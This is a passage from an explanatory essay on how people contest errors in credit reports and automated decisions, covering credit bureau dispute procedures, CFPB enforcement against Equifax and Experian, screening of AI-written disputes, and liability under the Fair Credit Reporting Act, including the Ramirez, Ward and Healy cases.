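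Under the SCHUFA ruling, that company has to answer to her if landlords rely heavily on its score. It still can't check the phone company's bills itself, so it needs a way to get an answer from the phone company. If a landlord's own agent combines the six reports without relying heavily on any of them, the landlord has made the decision, and she should contest it with the landlord. But if an employee makes a genuine final choice, Article 22 no longer applies, and she has to rely on her rights to see and correct the data.

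### An error in the person's favour

Now suppose Elizabeth really did miss a payment, but her bank recorded it as paid. A card issuer approves her. She has everything she needs to contest the record, but no reason to do so.

Huang and Grote's definition concerns people who receive an unfavourable decision, so it leaves out wrong decisions in a person's favour. The definition that Freiesleben and colleagues use covers wrong decisions in either direction, but their remedies depend on the individual coming forward. A system that relies on complaints will therefore remove errors that harm people faster than errors that help them, a pattern the FTC's accuracy study also showed.

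The institution has to find these errors itself, by checking a sample of records against outside evidence. When it finds one, it should tell Elizabeth before the correction harms her, because the institution may be wrong. She then needs the same six conditions to contest the correction. The same error can also help her in one place and hurt her in another, as when a record that overstates her income gets her a loan but loses her a benefit.

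### The burden of contesting

Contesting a record takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the rules, and the people most harmed by wrong records often have the least of all three. Several of the submissions Lyons and colleagues studied raised this objection. The accuracy studies of credit reports suggest the objection is serious, since people with expert help disputed far more of their reports than people who had to file for themselves.

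A right to contest can also protect a bad system. For four years, an Australian programme known as "robo-debt" compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people automated demands for money. The government should have had to prove each debt, but it pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. Some people won at a tribunal, but the government kept using the system for everyone else until a class action led it to concede that the programme was unlawful and agree to refunds. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contesting should be the "last line of defence".

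This is a good argument against relying on contest rights alone, but not for abolishing them, because the tribunal cases did help the people who brought them, and audits can miss an error that only the person concerned would recognise. Institutions should also have duties that don't depend on a complaint, such as showing people the important records before deciding, checking samples, and paying for help. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the system and can tell someone which questions to ask. This help costs money, and smaller firms would find it hardest to afford, but without it people with wrong records are left to deal with the errors themselves.

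Institutions should also have to treat a successful challenge as a warning about other records. If Elizabeth proves that the lender's agent counted one car loan twice, the lender should search for every other applicant whose loans the agent counted in the same way. Otherwise, each of those applicants would have to discover the error alone, even though the lender can search all its files.

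## What happens when people dispute a record

Suppose Elizabeth's bank never noticed its mistake, and she found the late payment herself when she checked her credit file. She has a current account statement showing that the money left in March. In the United States, she can dispute the record for free with any bureau that holds it. The law then requires the bureau to check the record, which is called a reinvestigation. According to the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, fixing an error generally means contacting the furnisher as well. All three bureaus hold the late payment, so she may have to file four disputes about one error.

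### From the dispute to the result letter

Elizabeth can file by post, by phone or online. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) with Equifax, which also covered the company's faulty credit scores, describes how Equifax reduces a consumer's explanation to one or two numeric codes. If she files online, she chooses from a list of descriptions that covers less than a quarter of the codes Equifax uses. The list may contain nothing like "you credited my payment to somebody else", so she picks the closest option, perhaps that the account status is wrong.

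Equifax then sends the bank a form through e-OSCAR, an online system it owns with three other reporting companies. The form holds the codes, sometimes a line or two of text, and any documents Elizabeth supplied. The bank replies with a two-digit code to tell Equifax to keep, change or delete the record. The form has no space for the bank to explain what it checked. Equifax's software usually carries out the instruction and generates a letter to her.

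| Step | Legal deadline | What gets passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth files | None | Her account of what happened and her bank statement |
| Bureau notifies the bank | 5 business days | One or two codes, sometimes a short text, documents |
| Bank replies and bureau decides | 30 days from filing, or 45 if she sends more evidence | A two-digit code and any new data |
| Bureau tells Elizabeth | 5 business days after it finishes | A standard letter and her revised report |

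When the CFPB described this system in 2012, the bureaus passed 85% of disputed items to furnishers, and only 26% of the forms included explanatory text. The bureaus generally did not forward the documents that people sent in. The form can now carry attachments, so an employee at the bank can look at Elizabeth's statement. The bureaus' reliance on furnishers has changed less. Equifax still refers most disputes about debts to them, and Experian settles only a minority itself, according to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025). Experian is contesting that lawsuit.

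The codes can also change what a dispute is about. The CFPB alleges that Experian's website told people to choose "Account paid in full" even if they had settled a debt for less than they owed. Experian then sent the furnisher a general code for disputes about an account's status or history. For disputes that came by post or phone, Experian's staff used a more precise code for settlements. A furnisher that received the general code might check whether the borrower had paid in full, find that she hadn't, and confirm the record without considering the settlement.

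### Investigating a claim or comparing two databases

Elizabeth's bank will confirm the late payment if it only compares the bureau's file with its own ledger, because both contain the same mistake. This comparison would catch errors such as a digit that changed in transmission, but not one that was in the ledger from the start. To investigate Elizabeth's claim, someone has to use the payment details on her statement to trace the money to the account that received it.

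The bureau can't do that, because it has no access to the ledger. This is the best argument for relying on furnishers, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever they reply. A bureau can notice when a reply conflicts with the evidence and follow up. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the great majority of replies without review, even when it held documents that contradicted them. Equifax also had no process for considering whether a furnisher was often wrong.

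In the Experian case, the CFPB alleges that the company accepted replies that could not be true, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a borrower first falling behind a month after paying off the loan. It also alleges that Experian sometimes changed such figures by preset rules until the entry looked consistent, without asking the furnisher which figure was right. If so, this could be worse than leaving the entry alone, because it removes the inconsistency that might have led a lender to question the entry.

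ProPublica describes a case in which better evidence made no difference. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her ex-husband, and her credit score fell by roughly 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. She then sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

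TransUnion did not comment on her case, but said it can't change a furnisher's information without sufficient documents and clear instructions from the consumer. A letter from the company managing the loan is probably the best document a consumer could provide.

### Evidence that nobody read

Equifax's staff did not look at most of the documents that people uploaded with online disputes, in violation of company policy. When they did look, they generally required a document to show the person's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. Equifax rejected otherwise reliable documents because they gave only part of the account number. It did not publish these requirements or tell people why it had rejected their documents.

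Equifax sent disputes about bankruptcies to an outside company that searched court records automatically. Until February 2023, it generally did not send that company the documents people had supplied. Its procedures also did not have staff check the federal courts' own online records, which are cheap and easy to search, even when someone's court papers contradicted the company's result.

Many people could not tell from the result letter what had happened. Some letters said that Equifax had both verified the disputed information and deleted it. About 250,000 letters between February 2022 and May 2023 said that a reinvestigation was still under way when it had finished. Others told about 50,000 people that their bankruptcy cases had been "discharged", meaning that a court had released them from their debts, when the courts had dismissed the cases.

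If Elizabeth gets a letter that says only "verified", she will naturally want to send the same statement again, but this can count against her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a bureau end a reinvestigation if it reasonably finds a dispute frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the person has not given enough information to investigate. The bureau must notify her within five business days, give its reasons and describe what is missing. Equifax's policy was to presume that a dispute was frivolous if the person had already disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, unless they supplied something new.

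Some rule like this is necessary to stop people from forcing a new investigation every week by sending the same letter, but it makes sense only if somebody investigated properly the first time. When Elizabeth sends the same bank statement for the third time, it doesn't count as new information, even if nobody has opened it. The order now requires Equifax to review the earlier disputes before it dismisses another one as frivolous.

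Equifax paid a $15 million penalty. It was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB dated the failures back to at least October 2017. If the volume was constant over that period, the penalty comes to about 23 cents per dispute, surely less than the cost of having someone read a document. The continuing duties matter more than the fine. Equifax must flag illogical replies, keep a full record of each dispute for three years, and track how often each furnisher confirms disputed records and how often people dispute them again. A furnisher that confirms nearly everything may have excellent records or may not be checking, and a high rate of repeat disputes would suggest that it isn't checking.

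### Deleted records that come back

A correction may not last, even after a successful dispute. Suppose Elizabeth's bank tells the bureau to remove the late payment but doesn't correct its own ledger. The bank's next monthly file could put the late payment back. Equifax allowed some furnishers to overwrite earlier corrections in this way.

By law, a bureau can return deleted information to a person's file, which is called reinsertion, only if the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell the person within five business days. Equifax usually kept a hidden trace of a deleted item so that its software could block the item if it was reported again, but this worked only if the new entry matched the old one almost exactly. If a debt collector sold the debt, the buyer could report it under a different name and the software would let it through.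 Equifax couldn't warn people about reinsertions it hadn't recognised, and when they complained, it coded the complaint as a first dispute. The CFPB similarly accuses Experian of using checks that stopped only the same furnisher from sending a deleted account again.

Reinsertion seems to have been uncommon among the participants in the FTC's 2012 accuracy study. In its 2015 follow-up, the FTC found two cases among the roughly 200 people whose reports had changed after a dispute, or about 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily have been as low as 0.1% or as high as 3.5%. The risk also varies around that average, because a debt that passes from one collector to another has many more chances to return to a report than a car loan that stays with one bank.

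### People who give up

The same follow-up is the best evidence of what people do when a dispute fails. The FTC surveyed 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, but only 38 of them planned to continue disputing it. Another 42 planned to give up, and four were undecided.

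The FTC did not establish who was right, and some of the disputes were probably mistaken, since 37 people changed their minds. Still, 42 of the 121, or more than a third, believed their record was wrong but planned to stop disputing it. In a bureau's statistics, they look the same as people who are satisfied with the answer, because both groups stop writing. A falling number of disputes is therefore weak evidence that records are getting better.

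If a borrower disputes a debt directly with a furnisher and the furnisher keeps reporting it, the furnisher must flag it as disputed. Sandler's 2021 study for the CFPB found these flags more often on the accounts of younger people, people with low scores and people in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. These groups may face more errors, or they may have more reason to check their files because lenders turn them down more often. The flags aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they suggest that a poor dispute process does the most harm to people who already find it harder to borrow.

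### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, ten days before it filed the Equifax order. Besides the failures already described, it alleges that Experian was late in sending more than two million disputes to furnishers between January 2018 and October 2021. It also alleges that Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries in 2019 and 2020 instead of investigating them on time, and later put some of them back. A person who checked her report before Experian restored an entry would have thought her dispute had succeeded.

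Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and told ProPublica that it investigates every dispute thoroughly. A new administration took over the CFPB within weeks of the filing, and the agency asked the court to pause the case while its acting director reviewed it. The judge refused in March 2025, according to Law360. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports that in May the court let claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act go forward but dismissed two claims of unfair practices because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury. The court also found that some claims were filed too late.

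The CFPB amended its complaint twice, and in October the court ordered Experian to answer the latest version. The latest ruling listed on the CFPB's web page about the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, is dated 26 January 2026. The page describes discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, as ongoing. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Millions of complaints

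Someone whose dispute fails can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a response. A complaint is separate from a dispute, though many people confuse the two. The bureaus disclose little about how they resolve ordinary disputes, so complaints are the main public evidence of how they treat people.

The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2019 and 5.8 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The number of people who complained may be lower, because one person can name up to four companies in a single submission. Elizabeth's late payment, for example, could produce four complaints, one about the bank and one about each bureau.

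The CFPB attributes the growth to several overlapping causes. Credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, use the complaint system as a business tool. Social media personalities urge followers to complain, and new companies try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. AI tools can now write and send complaints for people. The CFPB does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

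AI can't have started the rise, because complaints of all kinds nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots that could write a convincing letter were widely available. Complaints roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, when such tools were common, so AI may well have accelerated the rise. But many of the complaints are probably justified, since people also dispute more false entries when complaining is easier.

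The bureaus did not have the staff to read all this. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items, or about 222,000 items each. If they had handled every item themselves, working 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds per item, so software must have dealt with most of them. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff but would not say how many.

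### Did weaker enforcement lead to less relief?

ProPublica compared how the three credit bureaus answered complaints before and after the CFPB's new leadership cut back the agency's work in February 2025. It measured the relief rate, which is the share of complaints that a company reports closing with some benefit to the person, usually a change to their credit report.

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Relief rate |
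|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under a binding order from January 2025 | Mostly kept pace with complaints |
| Experian | Facing a lawsuit from January 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | Planned action never brought | About half its earlier level by October 2025 |

This seems consistent with the idea that enforcement makes bureaus correct records. Relief rates held up only at the bureau with a court-enforceable duty to fix its dispute process. The CFPB had approved a case against TransUnion in July 2024, but settlement talks stopped after the change of administration. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB also dropped six credit-reporting cases from previous years.

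The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit-repair firms file large numbers of them. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints but did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about its falling rate. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel. This change could explain part of the decline in its rate, though the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and caught genuine complaints.

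The CFPB's own figures and ProPublica's can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because ProPublica reported a rate and the CFPB a count. The three bureaus together closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That is a 62% increase, but complaints of all kinds more than doubled. If complaints against the bureaus grew at the overall pace, the share ending in relief fell by roughly a fifth. The combined total can also rise while one company's relief nearly disappears, as long as another company provides much more.

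A more serious problem is that the companies used the same labels differently. The CFPB says that some applied their own definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief". According to its annual report, when companies chose the wrong category, they most often chose "closed with explanation" even though the person had received relief. Some of the apparent sharp fall in Experian's relief could therefore be a change in labelling. The CFPB had already noted in December 2025 that Experian was reporting less relief and using more administrative responses, which return a complaint without addressing its substance.

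The public database leaves out about 469,800 complaints that companies returned in 2025 because they suspected fraud. A single bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of these returns. If ProPublica relied on that database, counting the returned complaints would make that bureau's relief rate even lower.

I doubt relabelling alone explains a fall from nearly 20% to under 1%, but three companies are too few to isolate the effect of enforcement. Equifax's order does not specifically mention CFPB complaints. Experian's rate collapsed while the CFPB was still suing it, so a pending lawsuit evidently did not have the effect that a binding order may have had. A high relief rate is also not necessarily good, because a bureau could reach 100% by deleting every item people complained about.

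A fair test would take random samples of complaints about each bureau from before and after February 2025 and have independent reviewers check them against contracts and payment records. Outsiders now have less evidence to use because the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing what people wrote in their complaints (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Its reason was that these narratives are a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences" (quoted in ProPublica's *Dispatches*, 2026). This is true of any collection of complaints, but the narratives also helped reporters and investigators find problems that a closure code would not reveal.

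### New conditions for complaining

In early 2026, the CFPB added notices to its complaint portal telling people to dispute a record with the credit bureau before filing a complaint. They must now declare that they have done so and wait until the dispute is over or 45 days have passed, the longest a credit bureau may take, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*.

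The CFPB made further changes on 24 June (Orrick, 2026). It issued a manual with standard definitions for closing complaints, which should make future relief rates easier to compare. People who create accounts must verify an email address and a mobile number, and anyone acting for someone else must disclose it. The CFPB also plans to check addresses. It is considering whether to let bureaus return a complaint without a substantive answer if the person has not disputed first or appears to be abusing the system.

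There is a good case for making people dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain to a regulator. A dispute triggers the bureau's legal duties and notifies the furnisher, while someone who complains too early is asking the regulator to pursue a company that may not have heard of the problem. But in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the agency seemed to be trying to deter people from complaining.

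The condition also depends on knowing who has disputed before, and the bureaus' records on this are poor or inconsistent. Since 2020, about 90% of the people whose complaints concern errors or failed investigations have said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as people claimed it. Differences in honesty are unlikely to explain the gap between Experian and TransUnion, especially since many people complain about both, so it must come largely from how the bureaus keep or search their records. If a bureau may return a complaint because it can't find an earlier dispute, it will benefit from keeping bad records.

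A receipt would solve much of this problem. The order against Equifax requires its website to give people a copy of their dispute and proof that the company received it. If every bureau issued a reference number and the complaint form asked for it, nobody would have to rely on either side's account of whether a dispute was received.

The delay is harder to fix. If Elizabeth disputes the late payment on 1 June and hears nothing, she can complain on 16 July, and the bureau then has up to 60 days, until 14 September, to give a final response. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond, so she should expect to wait about that long.

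### When software writes the dispute and the answer

Elizabeth could now ask an AI agent to do all this. It could read her report, notice the late payment, attach the statement, and file with the bank and all three bureaus in a few minutes. People who can't afford an expert would get the kind of help participants in the FTC's accuracy study received.

The same agent could dispute every negative entry in the file, true or false, and repeat the disputes each month. The CFPB says AI agents let bad actors flood its system with duplicate and spurious complaints, which makes genuine ones harder to handle. Courts may also face more lawsuits. Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, and Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that AI tools will probably increase the number further.

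Suppose the bureau and the bank also use agents. Elizabeth's agent writes two careful pages about a misdirected payment. The bureau's agent converts them into a status code. The bank's agent compares the ledger with the bureau's file, finds that they match, and confirms the record. Her agent files again, and the bureau's agent rejects the new dispute as a repeat. This could continue for months without anyone looking for the payment, even if every deadline was met.

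By law, a bureau must delete information it can't verify in time, so enough disputes at once can remove true records. A furnisher that automatically answers "verified" can also keep false records in place. In both cases, the result depends on whose software is faster rather than on whether Elizabeth paid.

Agents could also improve the answers. It was never realistic for 171 people to read millions of attachments, but an agent could open every bank statement, compare it with the disputed entry and send the furnisher a precise question, such as "Which account received this payment of $310 on 14 March?" The furnisher would need room on the form to answer. It would also need to trace the payment, because an agent that only compares databases will repeat the old mistake. AI makes bank statements easy to forge, so for important documents the bureau should confirm the payment with the bank that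 issued the statement.

### Screening out abuse

A bureau can investigate only so many disputes, so it has to screen them. Suppose a bureau receives 100,000 disputes a month, 20,000 of them about real errors. One screen checks whether each dispute identifies a specific entry and gives a reason that could be true. It rejects 90% of the baseless disputes, but also 10% of the valid ones. Another screen rejects any dispute that an AI tool seems to have written, and 70% of people use such tools, whether their disputes are valid or baseless.

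| Screen | Disputes left | Share about real errors | Valid disputes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 20% | 0 |
| Specific entry and plausible reason | 26,000 | 69% | 2,000 |
| No AI-written text | 30,000 | 20% | 14,000 |

The two screens reduce the work by similar amounts, but the ban on AI-written text doesn't separate valid disputes from baseless ones, and it rejects seven times as many people with real errors as the other screen does. The numbers are invented, but in general, knowing that a letter was written with AI helps identify baseless disputes only if people with baseless claims use AI more than people with valid ones. That may be true of some credit-repair firms' templates, but it will become less true as ordinary people start using the same tools.

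Screens that target the abuse itself should do better. An identity check can stop strangers from filing in Elizabeth's name, but people without a stable phone number would need another way to prove who they are. Disclosure rules can distinguish a daughter helping her father from a company filing 50,000 disputes, so a bureau could limit only the company's volume. It is less clear what Elizabeth should disclose if an agent files for her. If she approves the letter first, the agent is little more than a writing aid, but if it files without asking her, it looks more like a third party.

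A bureau could merge repeated, identical disputes into one case instead of rejecting them, and reopen the case if new evidence arrives or if nobody read the old evidence. Software can easily detect unread evidence if the bureau logs which documents a reviewer opened.

Every screen will still reject some valid disputes, and the bureau won't notice them from its overall accuracy. In the example, the better screen rejects 74,000 disputes, and more than 97% of those rejections are right. Yet it turns away one in ten people with a real error. If the bureau fully investigated a random sample of 1,000 rejected disputes each month, it should find about 27 valid ones. It could then correct those records, look for what they had in common and adjust the screen.

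## Who is liable for a wrong record

Suppose Elizabeth's bank wrongly insists that her March payment was late, and a mortgage lender charges her a higher rate because of it. She may be able to make the bank pay the difference, but under the Fair Credit Reporting Act this depends largely on where she sent her complaint.

The Act treats bureaus and furnishers differently. A bureau has to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports. Someone who sues a bureau has to show that its report was wrong, that its procedures were unreasonable, and that this failure injured her. If a normally reliable bank sends a well-formed record of a late payment, a bureau that adds it to the right file has probably acted reasonably, at least until Elizabeth disputes it.

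Congress added the duties of furnishers only in 1996, in § 1681s–2 of the U.S. Code. A furnisher must not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. Elizabeth's word alone does not give the bank reasonable cause. A bank that clearly gives its customers an address for reporting errors is exempt from this rule. It then has to stop reporting an item only if someone has notified it at that address that the item is wrong, and the item is in fact wrong.

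Furnishers must also correct errors they discover, mark disputed debts as disputed, and investigate many of the disputes that people send them directly. Only federal agencies and state officials can enforce these duties. A person can sue a furnisher only over what it does after a bureau forwards her dispute. The furnisher must then investigate, review everything relevant that the bureau sent, and report the result. It must change, delete or stop reporting any information that is wrong or that it can't verify.

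| Duty | Who has it | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable procedures for accuracy | Bureau | Yes |
| Not report known falsehoods | Furnisher | No |
| Investigate a dispute sent directly | Furnisher | No |
| Investigate a dispute that a bureau forwards | Furnisher | Yes |

Courts have made this distinction slightly less clear. According to BCLP's *Use of Compliance Condition Codes*, some have let people sue a furnisher for failing to mark a debt as disputed if the omission makes the report materially misleading.

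### The same letter sent to two addresses

Elizabeth sends the bank a letter and her account statement on 1 June. An employee compares the bureau's file with the bank's ledger, sees that they match, and replies that the record is accurate. In August, a mortgage lender sees the late payment and charges her $40 more a month. The bank investigated badly and kept reporting a false record after she told it about the error. But both failures breach duties that only officials can enforce, so she has no claim against the bank under the Act.

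Now suppose Elizabeth sends the same letter and statement to Equifax on 1 June, and Equifax forwards them to the bank. The same employee makes the same comparison and gives the same answer. This time she can sue. Under *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, she must prove that she disputed the information through a bureau, that it was inaccurate or incomplete, that the bank's investigation was unreasonable, and that the unreasonable investigation caused her an injury.

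This rules out compensation from the bank for harm before the dispute. If a landlord turned Elizabeth down in May because of the late payment, the bank's poor investigation in June cannot have caused the refusal. The bureau that sold the landlord her report probably followed reasonable procedures, so the Act may leave nobody liable for the lost flat.

The rules on direct disputes could also disadvantage people who use AI agents. A furnisher may ignore a direct dispute if a credit repair organisation prepared it. If Elizabeth pays for an agent that promises to improve her credit, the bank could argue that it need not answer the letter because the agent's provider is a credit repair organisation.

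### What a claim is worth

If a bureau or furnisher was negligent, the person can recover her actual losses and legal costs. For wilful violations, the U.S. Code's *§ 1681n. Civil liability for willful noncompliance* allows either actual losses or an amount between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that wilful violations include reckless ones.

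If Elizabeth pays $40 a month too much for two years before she refinances, she has lost $960. Few lawyers would take a case for a share of that, so the rule that a losing defendant pays her lawyer matters more to her than the damages do. Actual losses can also include emotional distress, which may be worth far more than the extra interest. In Ward's case, a jury awarded $500,000 for distress alone, but the Tenth Circuit overturned the verdict.

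She has to sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of when it happened. A late payment can stay in her file for seven years. If she first sees it in the sixth year, she may be too late to sue over the original report, though a new dispute would require the bank to investigate again.

The Act that gave Elizabeth the right to see her credit file also took away most of the older claims she might have based on it. She generally can't sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over what she learns from the file or from a refusal notice, even if it falsely says she doesn't pay her debts (U.S. Code, 2024). She can still sue a bureau, furnisher or recipient that supplied false information with malice or a wilful intent to injure her, but a bank that carelessly credits a payment to the wrong account has rarely acted with malice.

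The Act may prevent state legislatures from filling this gap. It overrides some state laws on credit reporting, and courts disagree about how many. According to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026), the CFPB interpreted the Act in October 2025 as generally overriding state laws that touch on broad areas of credit reporting.

### Wrong records that nobody received

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The dealer's credit check, from TransUnion, produced an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

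Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only those 1,853 could recover damages for unreasonable procedures. The other 6,332 lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the concrete harm required to sue in federal court.

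The majority reasoned that sending out a false report resembles defamation, which traditionally requires communicating the statement to a third party. It compared an alert that stays in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. The risk of TransUnion sending the report later could support a request for a court order to prevent it from doing so, but not a claim for damages.

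The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion had probably sent many of the other reports outside the seven months, because people tend to request their files when they are about to borrow. The Supreme Court called this a serious argument but required proof that particular people's reports had been sent. Justice Kagan, in dissent, did not think it speculative to infer that TransUnion had sent them, since selling credit reports was its business.

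The ruling greatly reduced what the error could cost TransUnion. The lower court had approved about $4,900 per person, or roughly $40 million in total. At the same rate, 1,853 people would receive about $9.1 million. The other 6,332 might have been able to sue in a state court, since the Act allows suits there and states set their own rules on standing.

Many records that AI agents write could go unread by any other institution. If an agent writes "multiple delinquencies" in the lender's store and no other institution reads it, Elizabeth probably can't get damages in federal court. The outcome is less clear if another lender's agent reads the entry but no person does. In a footnote about printing vendors and TransUnion's own staff, the Supreme Court noted that defamation generally requires evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". A defendant could argue that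 software only processes text. That argument should not matter if the second agent declines Elizabeth's application, because losing a loan is a concrete harm however it came about. It matters more if the agent only copies the entry into another store.

Harm is also hard to prove in cases about large groups. James Healy, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.* (2026), applied for life insurance in 2020. The insurer bought a medical report on him from Milliman, whose software collects health records, grades each one by risk and recommends whether to insure the applicant. The report included another person's Social Security number, liver disease and diabetes. Milliman marked these conditions with red flags, meaning the insurer could decline Healy without reviewing his application, and the insurer did so.

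Milliman matches about 13% of its information by name, birth date, postcode and gender instead of Social Security number, and it accepts near matches. Healy's lawyers found 311,226 reports that combined a conflicting Social Security number with at least one yellow or red flag. If a court found wilful violations and each report concerned a different person, the minimum damages would be about $31 million. But a conflicting number could be a typing error or belong to the family member who holds the insurance policy, so it doesn't prove that the health records are someone else's.

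The trial judge dismissed the group's claim for lack of direct evidence that every member was harmed. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the group needed some evidence before trial, but held that circumstantial evidence could be enough and told the judge to reconsider. This is a sensible compromise, because Milliman chose the matching method, and hundreds of thousands of people can't easily inspect one another's medical records to prove that it failed.

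### Is it inaccurate to report a debt that someone disputes?

A furnisher can settle some disputes by looking at a payment record, while others depend on what a contract means. Several trial courts used to dismiss the second kind of claim, reasoning that furnishers don't have to resolve legal disputes. The FTC argued in a court brief that the Act doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, and that furnishers could evade their duties by calling almost any dispute a legal one.

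The appeals courts have mostly moved away from the distinction between factual and legal disputes. In a Fourth Circuit case (2025), Roberts disputed a debt to a former landlord, and the debt collector, Carter-Young, only asked the landlord to confirm that the debt existed. A trial judge dismissed her claim as a legal dispute, but the appeals court held that legal disputes can support a claim too. The test is whether the furnisher could "objectively and readily" verify that the information was wrong.

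By July 2026, five regional appeals courts (the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits) had adopted this test. The Ninth Circuit instead asks whether the information is "patently incorrect" or materially misleading. The courts now disagree more about how easy a legal dispute must be to resolve than about whether one can count at all.

Ward's case shows how strict the new test can be. His daughter used his driving licence and Social Security number to rent a flat in Texas in his name, then failed to pay. National Credit Systems, which took over collecting the debt, reported it as his. Ward sent an identity theft report and evidence that he lived and worked in Colorado. He blamed an unknown thief, but admitted that the payslips in the application were his daughter's with his name on them and that he had lent her his licence before.

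The collector found that the licence on the application was Ward's and kept reporting the debt. A jury decided that its investigation was unreasonable, but the Tenth Circuit reversed the verdict because the collector could not readily tell whether Ward was his daughter's victim or her accomplice. A judge, not a jury, should decide whether a dispute meets the test if the material facts are not in question.

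This result makes sense because a debt collector can't put a father and daughter under oath, and if it had to delete a debt whenever someone alleged fraud, a dishonest borrower could erase a real debt by filling in a form. *Tenth Circuit Joins Growing Consensus*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the court distinguished an earlier case in which the Social Security number on the debt didn't match the consumer's. That mismatch gave the furnisher something to check besides the consumer's word.

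But the test is partly circular, because whether someone can readily verify a fact depends on how hard they look. The collector did not know that the online application came from the daughter's workplace, or that she had posted videos of herself living in the flat. If a court considers only the information the furnisher had, a thin investigation can make an error look impossible to verify. The Act also requires a furnisher to change, delete or block information it can't verify. Ward relied on this, but the Tenth Circuit held that it did not apply, because the collector had concluded that the debt was accurate. This seems to favour a furnisher that is confident over one that admits it doesn't know whether a debt is accurate.

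Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports an Eighth Circuit ruling that a furnisher may investigate less if it receives only a vague description of the dispute. If Elizabeth writes two careful pages about a misdirected payment but the bureau sends the bank only a code summarizing them, the bank could argue that it had little to investigate.

Her late payment should still pass the test in any of these courts, because the bank can trace the money. A summary saying she "has recently fallen behind" might also be actionable if she caught up long ago, since courts treat a materially misleading report as incomplete. An agent's note that she "may be unreliable" would probably fail, because it is an opinion and the institution has no document to check it against.

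### When regulators act

People can't enforce most of furnishers' duties themselves, so the effect of those duties depends on how actively officials enforce them. In 2012 the debt collector Asset Acceptance agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle FTC allegations that, among other things, it reported debts it had reason to believe were inaccurate and failed to investigate disputes properly.

The case against Honda's American finance arm did more for the people affected. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company let borrowers defer car payments and promised to report their accounts as current. The CFPB accused it of then reporting them as delinquent when they skipped those payments. In January 2025, Honda agreed to pay customers $10.3 million and a $2.5 million penalty, according to Goodwin. The borrowers did not each have to discover the errors, dispute them through a bureau and prove their losses.

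Penalties can in principle be much larger. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681s* lets the FTC seek up to $2,500, before adjustment for inflation, for each knowing violation that forms part of a pattern. At that rate, 10,000 false records could cost a furnisher $25 million. But this deters a furnisher only if it expects someone to bring the case. The CFPB has retreated from such cases, and Goodwin expects any new ones in 2026 to involve only the rules on furnishing.

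### The case for making furnishers pay

The economic argument for making furnishers liable has four premises: the furnisher can check a record most cheaply, it gains from reporting, it does not bear the harm when the record is wrong, and it will take more care if errors cost it more.

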